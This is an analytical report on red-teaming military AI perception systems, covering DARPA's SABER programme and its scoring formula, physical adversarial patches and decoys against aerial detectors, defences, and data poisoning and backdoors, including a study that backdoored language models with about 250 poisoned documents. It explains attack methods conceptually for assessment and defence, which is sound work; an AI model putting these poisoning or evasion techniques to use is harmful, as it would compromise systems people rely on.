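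A continuous cycle suits AI better than the six phases did, because retraining has no natural end. But it removes a clear milestone, since commanders can no longer just ask whether a system has been through its adversarial assessment. Somebody has to decide how much testing is enough, and the office best placed to insist on more has lost most of its staff. The old phases are probably still useful to a new AI red team as a checklist, even if nobody follows them in order.

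### SABER's hypothesis and teams

SABER, the programme Bastian was presenting, is DARPA's attempt to build an AI red team that can serve as a model for others, and to test it on real equipment. Its hypothesis is that a red team with the latest physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques, and procedures for combining them, can assess battlefield systems more effectively than a team without them. "Adversarial AI" here means methods that exploit the way a model learns or interprets its inputs. The programme covers discriminative models, which interpret sensor data, but not generative ones.

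Three kinds of team take part. Research teams from outside the government develop attack techniques, and one of them combines everyone's work into a single toolkit. Blue teams supply existing AI-enabled systems and help with the experiments. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effects. In the longer term, Bastian wants a software agent that takes a description of a system's pipeline and recommends which techniques to use, so that red teams don't have to choose at random.

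The government team therefore designs, takes and marks its own test. This may matter little in a research programme where everyone wants to know what works. But if the department used this arrangement for real assessments, it would lose the independence that the National Academies committee wanted. A team that has to show steady improvement has an incentive to choose conditions in which its attacks succeed.

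### Two exercises, eight experiments

SABER is scheduled to last 24 months, with four months of preparation, then two nine-month exercises, then two months for writing up. In the first exercise, an uncrewed ground vehicle drives itself across rough terrain to a goal. The blue team tries to raise the vehicle's average speed, and the red team tries to lower it by degrading the vehicle's perception of the terrain. One prospective bidder assumed the vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving, and DARPA's reply did not correct this. In the second exercise, a rotary-wing drone has to complete reconnaissance or strike missions even when electronic warfare cuts it off from its human operator.

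Each exercise has experiments of about a week in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In month 1 the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline score. It then adds the newly developed techniques, and DARPA's targets for months 3, 6 and 9 are scores 10, 20 and 40 per cent above the baseline.

Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratory demonstrations, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). DARPA wants conditions in SABER to be much harder for the attacker. The red team starts without passwords, model weights or preinstalled backdoors on the sensors. A patch it places in a field has to work despite glare, weather and a changing angle of view, and against several sensors at once. The ground vehicle will probably carry ordinary cameras, thermal cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A printed pattern that confuses a camera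 may have no effect on lidar.

### What the experiments can show

DARPA plans to vary how much the red team knows. Besides white-box and black-box runs, it plans "gray-box" runs, with partial knowledge, and "hidden-box" runs, in which the attacker presumably can't even query the model. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in Bastian's solicitation that nobody will give the team access in advance. Perhaps the team receives information in some runs that it has to obtain itself in others. If DARPA runs the same attack at several levels of access, it will directly test the National Academies committee's finding that a protected network makes many attacks impractical.

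DARPA will also vary how stealthy the attacks are. It sets no limit on the computing power an attack can use but will count it in the score. Computing power matters because an attack that needs a data centre for a week is a different threat from one that needs a laptop for an hour.

Bastian chose the two machines to be as different as possible. The vehicle has sensors at ground level, and more kinds of them than the drone. It carries its own lighting and moves in two dimensions along fairly predictable paths. The drone views its surroundings from the air, relies on ambient light, and can move freely in three dimensions. Bastian inferred that attack procedures developed on these two machines should also apply to new battlefield systems.

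Tests on a vehicle and a drone are a weak basis for predicting whether an attack would work on the target recogniser. If an attack stops the vehicle but not the drone, the result won't show whether the lighting, the sensors or the freedom of movement made the difference, because all three differed. An attack that works on both is more promising, but both machines use perception to steer themselves, whereas the target recogniser only labels what it sees. Its owner would therefore learn little from an attack that works by making a machine brake or turn.

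A bigger problem with the test of the hypothesis is that the experiments compare one team with itself at an earlier date, while Bastian's claim is about teams with and without the new tools. By month 9 the red team will have studied the same vehicle for eight months, and it would probably have improved with the old tools too. DARPA could separate the effect of the new tools from the effect of experience by having a second team use only existing tools throughout. A cheaper option would be for the same team to repeat its month 1 attacks in month 9, which would at least show whether the vehicle or the conditions had changed.

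The blue team may change as well. DARPA has excluded making the blue systems more robust from SABER's scope, but it will share the red team's findings with the developers of those systems. If the developers repair a weakness between experiments, the red team's score may fall even if its methods have improved. If they repair nothing, the scores are easier to compare, but the exercise doesn't test whether a repair works, which was the point of the loop in phases 3 and 4. Any published score should come with a record of what the blue team changed.

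### No public results yet

No results from SABER were public by early December 2026. DARPA's web page, *SABER*, describes the programme's aims and the gap it is meant to fill. The programme seems to have started late. DARPA told bidders to expect a launch in early November 2025, but BAE Systems won its $3.9 million contract only in early February 2026, and DARPA announced a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin later that month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests.

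If the 24 months began in February, then the ground-vehicle exercise started in June and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. Participants need a Secret clearance and DARPA has to approve any publication, so the scores may never be published. The lack of published results therefore doesn't suggest that the experiments went badly.

### How the score works

The solicitation calls the score AI red team effectiveness, and the slides abbreviate it to R:

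R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is N/B, the blue system's performance under attack (N) divided by its performance without the attack (B). T is the time needed to produce and deliver the attack, and C is the cost. DARPA will scale both to between 0 and 1, using a method it will choose after the baseline experiment. The three θs are weights that add up to 1 and reflect what matters in the exercise. A red team raises R by doing more damage, working faster or spending less.

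Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, and that an attack has T = 0.5 and C = 0.3. The vehicle normally averages 5 metres per second, and the attack cuts this to 2, so P = 2/5 = 0.4. The sum in the brackets is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.2 + 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.4, and R = 1/0.4 = 2.5. If a better attack takes the same time and money but cuts the speed to 1 metre per second, P falls to 0.2 and the sum falls to 0.3. R then rises by a third to 3.33, which meets the month 6 target but not the month 9 target.

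| Speed under attack (m/s) | P | Sum in brackets | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (no effect) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.33 |
| 0 (vehicle stopped) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.00 |

Because R is a reciprocal, equal reductions in speed raise the score by different amounts. Slowing the vehicle from 3 to 2 metres per second adds 0.5, while slowing it from 1 metre per second to a standstill adds 1.67. How hard a percentage target is to reach therefore depends on the baseline.

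A red team could also meet the 40 per cent target without doing any more damage. It needs to raise R from 2.5 to 3.5, so the sum must fall from 0.4 to about 0.286. It could do this by leaving the vehicle at 2 metres per second and cutting both time and cost by 57 per cent. That would be useful progress, since an enemy can repeat a quick, cheap attack. But a commander would want to know whether the 40 per cent gain came from a slower vehicle or a cheaper attack.

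With these weights, a team that does nothing also scores quite well. It spends no time or money and leaves P at 1, so the sum is 0.5 and R is 2. An attack that slows the vehicle to 3 metres per second, with T = 0.5 and C = 0.3, also scores 2. One that slows it to 2 metres per second but uses the maximum time and money scores only 1.43. DARPA could avoid this by requiring a minimum effect before an attack counts. It should in any case publish P, T and C separately, which would fit the solicitation's stated aim of showing a range of possible trade-offs rather than a single best attack.

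Average speed also captures only some kinds of harm. An attack that sends the vehicle quickly to the wrong place, or makes it drive too fast over dangerous ground, might leave P at 1 or even raise it. The exercise would have to record such failures another way.

### The drone score and the meaning of risk

The slides make a mistake in the drone exercise by listing B as the mission success rate but N as the failure rate. Suppose the drone normally completes 90 per cent of its missions, and an attack makes 60 per cent fail. With the same weights, time and cost as before, P = 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and R is about 1.88. If a stronger attack makes 80 per cent fail, P rises to 0.89 and R drops to 1.55, so the red team would lose points for causing more failures.

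This is probably a slip. The slides elsewhere define N as the blue system's performance under attack, and Bastian's solicitation, released the same day, describes the drone exercise as an attempt to reduce the success rate. The solicitation also requires P to lie between 0 and 1, but dividing a failure rate of 95 per cent by a success rate of 90 per cent would give more than 1. If N is the success rate under attack, 40 and 20 per cent of missions succeed under the two attacks, and R rises from 2.37 to 3.21, as it should.

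The value 1/R works better as a rough measure of how well a system resists attack, although Bastian's slides confusingly describe it as a proxy for operational security risk. A low value means that an attack is easy, damaging, or both. In the ground-vehicle example, the red team's better attack lowers 1/R from 0.4 to 0.3 because it slows the vehicle further for the same effort. If 1/R measured risk, this drop would mean that the vehicle had become safer.

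Even if the scale were reversed, R would not measure risk, because the formula leaves out how likely an enemy is to try the attack and how much a slow vehicle would harm the mission. R also depends on the red team's skill. A poor team will get a low R against almost any system, which could make a fragile system look secure, so the department could compare two systems fairly only if equally capable teams had attacked both.

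## Attacks through what the system senses

An evasion attack changes what a model senses during use so that the model gives a wrong output. It is the main form of attack for adversaries who never breach the network, because it requires only some control over what reaches the sensor and no access to the training data.

People can evade some AI systems without using any mathematics. Engineers on DARPA's Squad X programme trained a system to detect people approaching a squad, using six days of data from Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor unnoticed, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The story comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, as reported in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security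 camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

The Marines deliberately created a distribution shift. The model had learned what people look like when they walk, so the Marines avoided looking like that. This is an anecdote about one day and a small training set, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. More varied training data would probably have helped the model detect the somersaulting Marines, but only if the engineers had thought to include somersaults.

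### Why chosen changes beat random noise

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. An evasion attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, a paper on defending aerial car detectors, set this out as a search for the most harmful change. With a cap on how far each pixel may move, the search is:

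maximise L(f(x + δ), y), where no pixel of δ is larger than ε

Here x is the original image, y the correct answer, f the model and L the loss. The attacker chooses δ, the change to the image, and ε is the cap on the size of δ. A small ε keeps the change hard for a person to see.

Suppose a simple recogniser scores a 1,000-pixel image by multiplying each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so all 1,000 changes together lower it by 0.2.

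Random noise of the same size raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of the effect cancels. The typical total is √1,000 × 0.0002, or about 0.006. If the recogniser reports a launcher at any score above 0.5 and this image scores 0.6, the chosen change hides the launcher, but noise almost never would. A tester could add noise to thousands of such images without causing an error and learn very little about what an adversary could do. The gap widens with image size. With a million pixels of the same weights, the chosen change has 1,000 times the effect of the noise, compared with 32 times here.

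A neural network behaves almost linearly over very small changes to its input. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives each pixel's effective weight for that image, and shifts each pixel in the direction that pushes the network toward a wrong answer.

### What a physical attack has to survive

The formula lets the attacker set every pixel. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that anyone who can do that already has access to the data passing from the camera to the model, and could probably do more damage in other ways. An attacker without network access has to alter the scene or interfere with the sensor, so the pixels also depend on distance, angle, light and the camera.

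In the best-known physical demonstration, from 2017, Eykholt and colleagues put printed patterns on road signs and tested them at different distances and angles. A classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a result the National Academies committee cited. The patterns still worked when the viewpoint changed somewhat, but a car approaches a sign at close range and from a predictable direction, whereas a drone may see a launcher from any side and from much further away.

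To make a pattern that survives such changes, researchers use a method called Expectation over Transformation. They simulate many viewing conditions and choose the δ that gives the highest average loss across them. The resulting pattern works fairly well across these conditions but will not be the best one for any single view.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how much that compromise reduced an attack's success on 24 simulated images taken from almost directly overhead. Their target was a segmentation model, which labels each pixel as vehicle or background. Patterns made for one image at a time succeeded on all 24 images, while a single printable pattern meant for every vehicle and height succeeded on 10. Fooling a single image is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work in the field.

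Distance also removes detail. In the same simulation, a decal two metres wide spans about 36 pixels when each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, and detail smaller than a pixel blurs away. The limited colours of a printer did not consistently weaken the attack. When Shrestha and colleagues restricted the pattern to colours they had measured from a real printer, success rose on three of six segmentation models and fell on some others.

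### Patches, camouflage, decoys and interference

A patch is a bounded pattern on or near the object. Researchers have studied patches heavily, probably because they are cheap to print and easy to paste into existing images. Camouflage covers or recolours the whole object, and may be an optimised pattern or an ordinary net.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a RAND study for the Department of Defense by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies. One reason it gave was that cheaper methods often work better. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can throw a sheet over the sign. This is a good argument against spending a red team's whole budget on optimised patterns, but it doesn't make the recogniser any safer, because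 the recogniser would still miss a launcher under a sheet. The problem also goes beyond ordinary camouflage, because a person watching the video would have noticed a cardboard box moving towards the sensor.

A decoy makes the model report something that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues note that enough false reports would occupy the people who check them, at least until those people gave up on the AI. They left decoys for later work. Bastian's slides on SABER show a decoy and a camouflaged target facing an infrared recogniser, but he labelled the attacks "notional".

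Interference changes the energy a sensor receives. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes of a moving radar, and a metal corner reflector sends back such a strong echo that it can obscure an object beside it. When Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors on military vehicles, their model's mean average precision, a standard score that combines precision and recall, fell from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised its score to 56 per cent.

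They therefore judged reflectors a poor tactic, also because a bright spot attracts attention. But retraining helps only after someone has noticed the attack. They estimated that a software update can take hours, and that the time needed to detect the threat is "highly variable" and depends partly on luck. The enemy might need the tactic to work for only one afternoon, so the update could come too late.

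### Trials with printed patches

Hartnett and colleagues' trial had the most discouraging results for an attacker. They drove a Jeep around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They recorded 22 videos and tested four versions of one detector. In digital tests, their larger patch cut one version's mean average precision from 45 per cent to zero. In the field, they attached four-foot-wide patches to the Jeep or laid them along its route, but found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

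The team concluded that adversarial examples, with current methods, do not seriously threaten detectors that work from overhead images. The trial is too weak to support that, because it shows only that a patch made without regard to scale fails at a distance. Shrinking a digital patch by about a tenth removed its effect, yet the team had optimised only one patch for changes in size. Some of the digital patches corresponded to a square 48 metres wide on the ground, and the team printed them about 40 times smaller. The patches were also meant to attract false detections, so even a working one on the roof would not have hidden the Jeep.

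Zhang and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same trial, reported that the patches disrupted the detectors' outlines of the Jeep when the drone was below roughly 100 feet (30 metres), in one case splitting it into two objects.

Printed patches have worked better elsewhere. Wang and colleagues put them on car roofs below a fixed camera over a side street. An ordinary detector, which they had fine-tuned for that street, gave cars an average confidence of 0.96 without a patch and 0.38 with one. Detectors usually report an object only when confidence is above 0.50. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports trials from about 40 metres above a side street, where roof patches reduced a detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. From a drone at 60 metres, confidence was between 21 and 75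 per cent of normal. These measurements may be older, because the caption cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues.

Height seems to explain much of the difference. For near-vertical views in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the success rate fell steeply as the camera rose:

| Height of camera | Success rate against one segmentation model |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 6.7% |
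| 50–63 m | 3.6% |

The patch's effect depends on how many pixels it covers, though, not on height itself, so a better lens at 120 metres could give the model the same view of the patch as a cheap camera at 30. If a red team reports only its drone's height and not the pixel count, others can't apply the result to another camera.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed a decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from scaled-down heights. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. That result is consistent with any true success rate up to 13.3 per cent, including the 12.1 per cent their simulation had predicted. They warn against applying the bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

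### How much of the effect comes from the pattern?

A patch on a car roof hides part of the car whatever its pattern, so testers need a plain or random patch of the same size as a control to learn what the optimised pattern adds. In Woo and Lee's digital test, the detector's mean average precision fell from 56 per cent to 6 with the optimised roof patch and to 20 with a random one. Although the random patch alone produced nearly three-quarters of the loss, Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern. The detector's confidence supports them better, since it fell by 73 per cent with the optimised patch and 29 per cent with the random one.

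Shrestha and colleagues found that between half and nine-tenths of their success against detectors came from the presence of a decal, whatever its pattern. In Wang and colleagues' digital tests, the pattern mattered far more. Random patches left most of the fine-tuned detectors at a confidence of roughly 0.78 to 0.90, while a patch optimised on another model reduced all but the team's own detector to between 0.31 and 0.48. Because the effect of the pattern varies so much, a red team should print a plain patch for every optimised one. If both hide the launcher equally well, the owner needs better training data on partly covered vehicles, and a defence against special patterns would be wasted.

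Digital tests can also rank attacks wrongly. In Woo and Lee's simulation, strips placed around a car reduced confidence more than a patch on its roof, but in the physical trials the roof patch generally did better. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips, or a change of viewpoint, spoiled the effect, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

### From missed frames to missed vehicles

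Most of these figures are for single images, but a target recogniser processes video. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, at 30 frames a second, an attack that succeeds on 99 per cent of frames would still let the recogniser identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. They thought this would be enough for good software to track the vehicle.

The calculation works only if the failures are spread evenly through the video. Successive frames show nearly the same view, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. An attack could hide a launcher for ten minutes, expose it for six seconds as the drone turns, and still have a 99 per cent success rate. The red team should report the longest time the launcher stayed off the map as well as the share of frames in which the model missed it.

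An attack's success also depends on what the surrounding software does with a single detection. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests on commercial driving systems, which commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. Success rates measured on the model alone could be wrong by about 50 percentage points for the whole system. If a target recogniser's map keeps every launcher detection it receives, hiding a launcher becomes much harder, but planting a false one becomes easier because a decoy has to work only once.

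### Attacks built on another model

An attacker without the recogniser can optimise a pattern on a substitute and hope that it also works on the original. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten categories. The classifier identified 73 per cent of normal images correctly. They attacked it with varying knowledge of its training data and its architecture (the arrangement of its layers).

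| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping the model secret raised accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points, and guessing would score about 10 per cent. This casts some doubt on the committee's Finding 5-1, which relies on denying the enemy access to the model. But the attacker in this experiment could alter every pixel, and the images were tiny, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that use a painted vehicle.

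Wang and colleagues tested a case closer to the target recogniser. They optimised a patch on a general car detector, of a kind an attacker could often download, then used it on a copy fine-tuned for one street. Confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.36. A supplier who adapts a public model may therefore pass on its weaknesses, although this test also gave the attacker the defender's training images, an assumption that favours the attacker. On a much smaller detector of a newer design, the same patch reduced confidence only from 0.66 to 0.55.

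It is hard to predict how well an attack designed for one model will work on another. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decal with full access to two models, then tried it on others. It succeeded in about 15 per cent of cases against the segmentation model they had designed it for, 3.5 per cent against another, and 78 per cent against a third. They describe the third model's baseline as anomalous, but the spread is still a reason to test the actual recogniser rather than rely on results from a similar one.

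Keeping spare models in reserve, as the committee suggested with its "battle reserve", makes each model less accurate under attack if they must all share the same limited training data. When Zhang and colleagues split the training images among three models, each was only 10 to 12 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 18 per cent for a model trained on all the images. They recommend the approach only where theft of the model is a serious possibility.

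### Does a second sensor help?

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining data from several sensors to make attacks harder. Whether this protects the system depends on the rule for combining the results.

Suppose an attack hides a launcher from the camera 90 per cent of the time and from the radar 50 per cent of the time, independently. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the system misses the launcher in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent of cases. If both must detect it, the system misses it in 1 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 95 per cent of cases. The stricter rule protects against decoys, which now have to fool two sensors, but it makes hiding easier. A sensible system might put a launcher on the map when either sensor reports it and require both before anyone fires. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because an enemy can choose a covering that works against both sensors.

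### Finding 5-2 and current defences

Finding 5-2 lists the National Academies committee's concerns about unrealistic benchmarks, the trade-offs of robustness, and defences that work only against known attacks. Other work supports the concern about benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, while Wang and colleagues expect a real deployment site to yield only hundreds of labelled ones. Woo and Lee's trials show that even a digital test with aerial images can make the wrong attack look more effective. DARPA similarly complains that physical tests usually take place under "relatively pristine control".

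The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers to the attacked images:

choose the parameters that minimise the average, over the training images, of the highest loss any allowed δ can cause

Adversarial training is slow and can be unstable because the developers have to solve the attacker's problem repeatedly as the model changes. According to Wang and colleagues' review of earlier work, it can reduce accuracy on normal images by up to 20 per cent, and one method for object detectors reduced mean average precision by 36 per cent. When they tried adversarial training on their own small dataset, it gave poor results in every setting. The National Academies committee warned that too much of this training could let an adversary with limited access work out which attacks the developers had prepared for.

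Wang and colleagues' alternative, ARMOR, trains the model without optimised attacks. In some training images, the developers black out everything except the cars and paste random patches onto the cars, so that the model learns to rely on the car and ignore the patch. They then mix the original images back in, because a model trained only on blacked-out backgrounds detects many cars that are not there.

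ARMOR kept an average confidence of 0.62 against an attacker who knew the defence and had the model, while the other defences fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. It kept 0.75 against printed patches made without that knowledge. The committee's claim about new attacks was therefore too sweeping, since ARMOR resisted patterns it had not been trained on. But those patterns were all patches, so the results give no evidence that ARMOR would help against a net or a decoy.

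The defence also did less well against the informed attacker than the average suggests. Confidence varied from car to car with a standard deviation of 0.20, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars were still below the 0.50 threshold. When the researchers changed how they optimised the patch, average confidence dropped to 0.48, so a red team that had stopped after its first attempt would have overrated the defence.

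On normal images, ARMOR reduced confidence only slightly, to 0.92 compared with 0.96 for ordinary fine-tuning, and average precision did not change. With motion blur and no patch, its confidence fell to 0.65, while the ordinary model's stayed at 0.95. The trade-off that the committee described appeared only when conditions got worse. Drones routinely produce blurred images, so the acceptance test for a robust model should include them.

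Certified robustness provides a mathematical guarantee rather than a test result. In randomised smoothing, for example, the model processes many noisy copies of an image and its answers are combined. If one answer leads by a large enough margin, no change to the image below a calculated size can alter the result. The committee noted in 2023 that such methods applied to restrictive cases, tended to reduce performance and often needed a lot of computing, though it cited progress on image classifiers.

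These problems remain for object detectors. Wang and colleagues describe certified defences as rare in this field, and one of the few breaks down when there are several patches or a large one. Randomised smoothing needs thousands of model runs per frame. At 30 frames a second, even 1,000 runs per frame would mean 30,000 runs a second, which would be difficult for a computer on a small drone.

A guarantee also covers only the changes it specifies. A guarantee for one patch up to half a metre wide does not cover a net over the whole launcher, and no calculation can restore what the net hides from the camera. A supplier who offers a certified recogniser should therefore have to state the type and size of change the certificate covers, so that the red team can start with attacks just outside those limits.

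## Attacks through training data, suppliers and model access

Patches and camouflage exploit weaknesses that a finished model already has, but an attacker who gains access during development may be able to choose the model's weaknesses. Poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Ordinary tests often expose poisoning that only makes a model less accurate, but they miss a backdoor, which stays inactive until the model receives its trigger. Other attackers leave the model unchanged and try to copy it or learn what data it was trained on.

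### Where tampering can enter

The target recogniser's supplier will probably start from public data or a public model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes large image collections hosted across many web domains. Some domains expire, and whoever buys one controls the images that developers later download from it. Anyone can also download a public model, plant a backdoor in it and upload it again under a similar name. An attacker who can edit a model's weights may need very little data. In one experiment that the report cites, researchers planted backdoors in language models with 15 pairs of examples.

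A dishonest contractor could also plant a backdoor by labelling every launcher that carries a certain symbol as a truck, though a second person checking the same images might notice. The National Academies committee considered backdoors that leave the labels unchanged "particularly insidious". For example, an enemy army could paint a white bar on its trucks, and only on its trucks, wherever drones can see them. The label "truck" would be correct every time, but the model may learn to rely on the bar. The army could then paint the bar on its launchers so that the model mistakes them for trucks. Retraining on field data gives the enemy repeated chances to do this without entering any network.

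### What the model learns, and why it still passes

Suppose a supplier trains the recogniser on 10,000 ordinary pictures of launchers, and an attacker has added 100 pictures of launchers with a small painted square and labelled those pictures "truck". Training reduces the loss over all the pictures together. To match all the labels, the model must recognise launchers by their shape but classify them as trucks when the square is present, and it has enough capacity to learn both rules.

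A tester then scores the model on 1,000 withheld pictures of launchers, none of which has a square. The pictures never trigger the second rule, so the score looks like that of a model that has not been tampered with. In the field, a launcher with the square appears on the operator's map as a truck.

Models can learn such shortcuts without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans" (a trojan is a backdoor) and give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. An enemy who discovers a natural trojan can exploit it just like a planted one. Investigators may therefore be unable to tell from the model alone whether anyone tampered with it, but the owner needs to repair it either way.

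Reese and colleagues report on a 2024 competition that used an image classifier with 16 planted backdoors. Small patches used as triggers set off their backdoors in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, but everyday objects such as a fork or a chair did so in only 18 to 43 per cent. These figures come from one model, but if they hold more widely, an enemy has to choose between a conspicuous patch that usually works and an innocent-looking object that often fails. A physical trigger must also work despite distance, blur and changes of angle, as an adversarial patch must.

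### How few poisoned examples are enough

Earlier research on poisoning language models usually assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the training data. Larger models would then be safer, because the attacker would have to supply more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

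With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), or 0.00016 per cent. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

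Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack on a released model. They trained models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour to teach, and did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened with continued training on clean text. The study used no images, so its figure of 250 poisoned documents is not a safe estimate for a target recogniser.

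It does suggest that an owner should ask how many images an enemy could insert, not only what share of the data they would make up. Spot checks become weaker as a dataset grows. If 250 images in a million are poisoned, an inspector who examines 1,000 at random has about a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Examining 10,000 raises the chance to about 92 per cent, but the inspector still has to recognise a poisoned image as suspicious.

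### Too many triggers to try

Testers cannot find a backdoor by trying every trigger. A 10 by 10 patch of black or white pixels has 2^100 possible patterns, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tested a billion patterns a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the patch could also be in any of 991 × 991 = 982,081 positions. Other triggers vary in size and colour, or aren't patches.

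A tester who has the model's weights can use trigger inversion to search for a backdoor without trying every possible trigger, which would be impossible. The method starts with a blank pattern and uses the model's gradients to adjust it until adding it to many different images pushes the model towards one label. The tester repeats this for every label. If the pattern for "truck" is far smaller than the pattern for any other label, the model may have a backdoor. The search has to assume something about the trigger's form, so one that looks for small patches can miss a trigger spread faintly over the whole image.

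### Planting a backdoor safely

A red team can study backdoors without poisoning a real supply chain. It trains a backdoor with a distinctive trigger and a harmless effect into a copy of the recogniser, and keeps the copy on an isolated test network. It then gives the testers a mixture of clean and backdoored models without saying which is which. The testers' score must count false alarms as well as missed backdoors, because otherwise they could get a perfect score by rejecting every model.

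IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the largest exercise of this kind, TrojAI, in 2020. Its test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams submitted detection software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran it on hidden models inside virtual machines with no network connection.

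The test teams had to make the planted models accurate and fairly resistant to ordinary adversarial examples, because otherwise a detector could have scored well just by spotting badly trained models. Even so, false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A defence red team should prepare its planted models with the same care, or it will learn only that its testers can recognise bad training.

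The red team can plant a backdoor in a model to test whether inspection finds the backdoor and what its trigger does to the mission, but this doesn't show whether an enemy could have planted it. To test that, the team could send harmless marked images through the supplier's real collection process, with the owner's permission, and count how many reach the training set before someone removes them.

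### What TrojAI found

Two detection methods did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when the tester has clean models for comparison, but it performs much worse on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues considered it arguably the most successful method, especially as the models grew.

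A detector can have a high average score and still perform poorly against one type of attack. Before one round on software that identifies malicious Android apps, the test team tried existing detection methods. The best had an overall AUC of 0.87. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen planted model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The same detector scored only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. A red team that had planted only models with triggers chosen in other ways would have greatly overrated the detector.

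Detection methods that worked on images often failed on language, and Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection as obsolete for large language models. Detection was much easier when developers had adapted a known model, because testers could examine what had changed. A department could therefore require suppliers to hand over the starting model and a record of every later change.

TrojAI's researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is mild reassurance at best, because the detectors miss some backdoors and the models a defence department buys may not be in a public repository.

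### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest developer can deliver a model with a backdoor that no practical detector can find. The developer keeps a secret key and can use it to change any input slightly so that the model gives the wrong answer. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from one built honestly. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

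The theorem has a black-box and a white-box version, named for the inspector's access, not the attacker's. A white-box inspector has the training data and every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) calls the white-box guarantee strictly stronger, because this inspector can run every black-box test and more.

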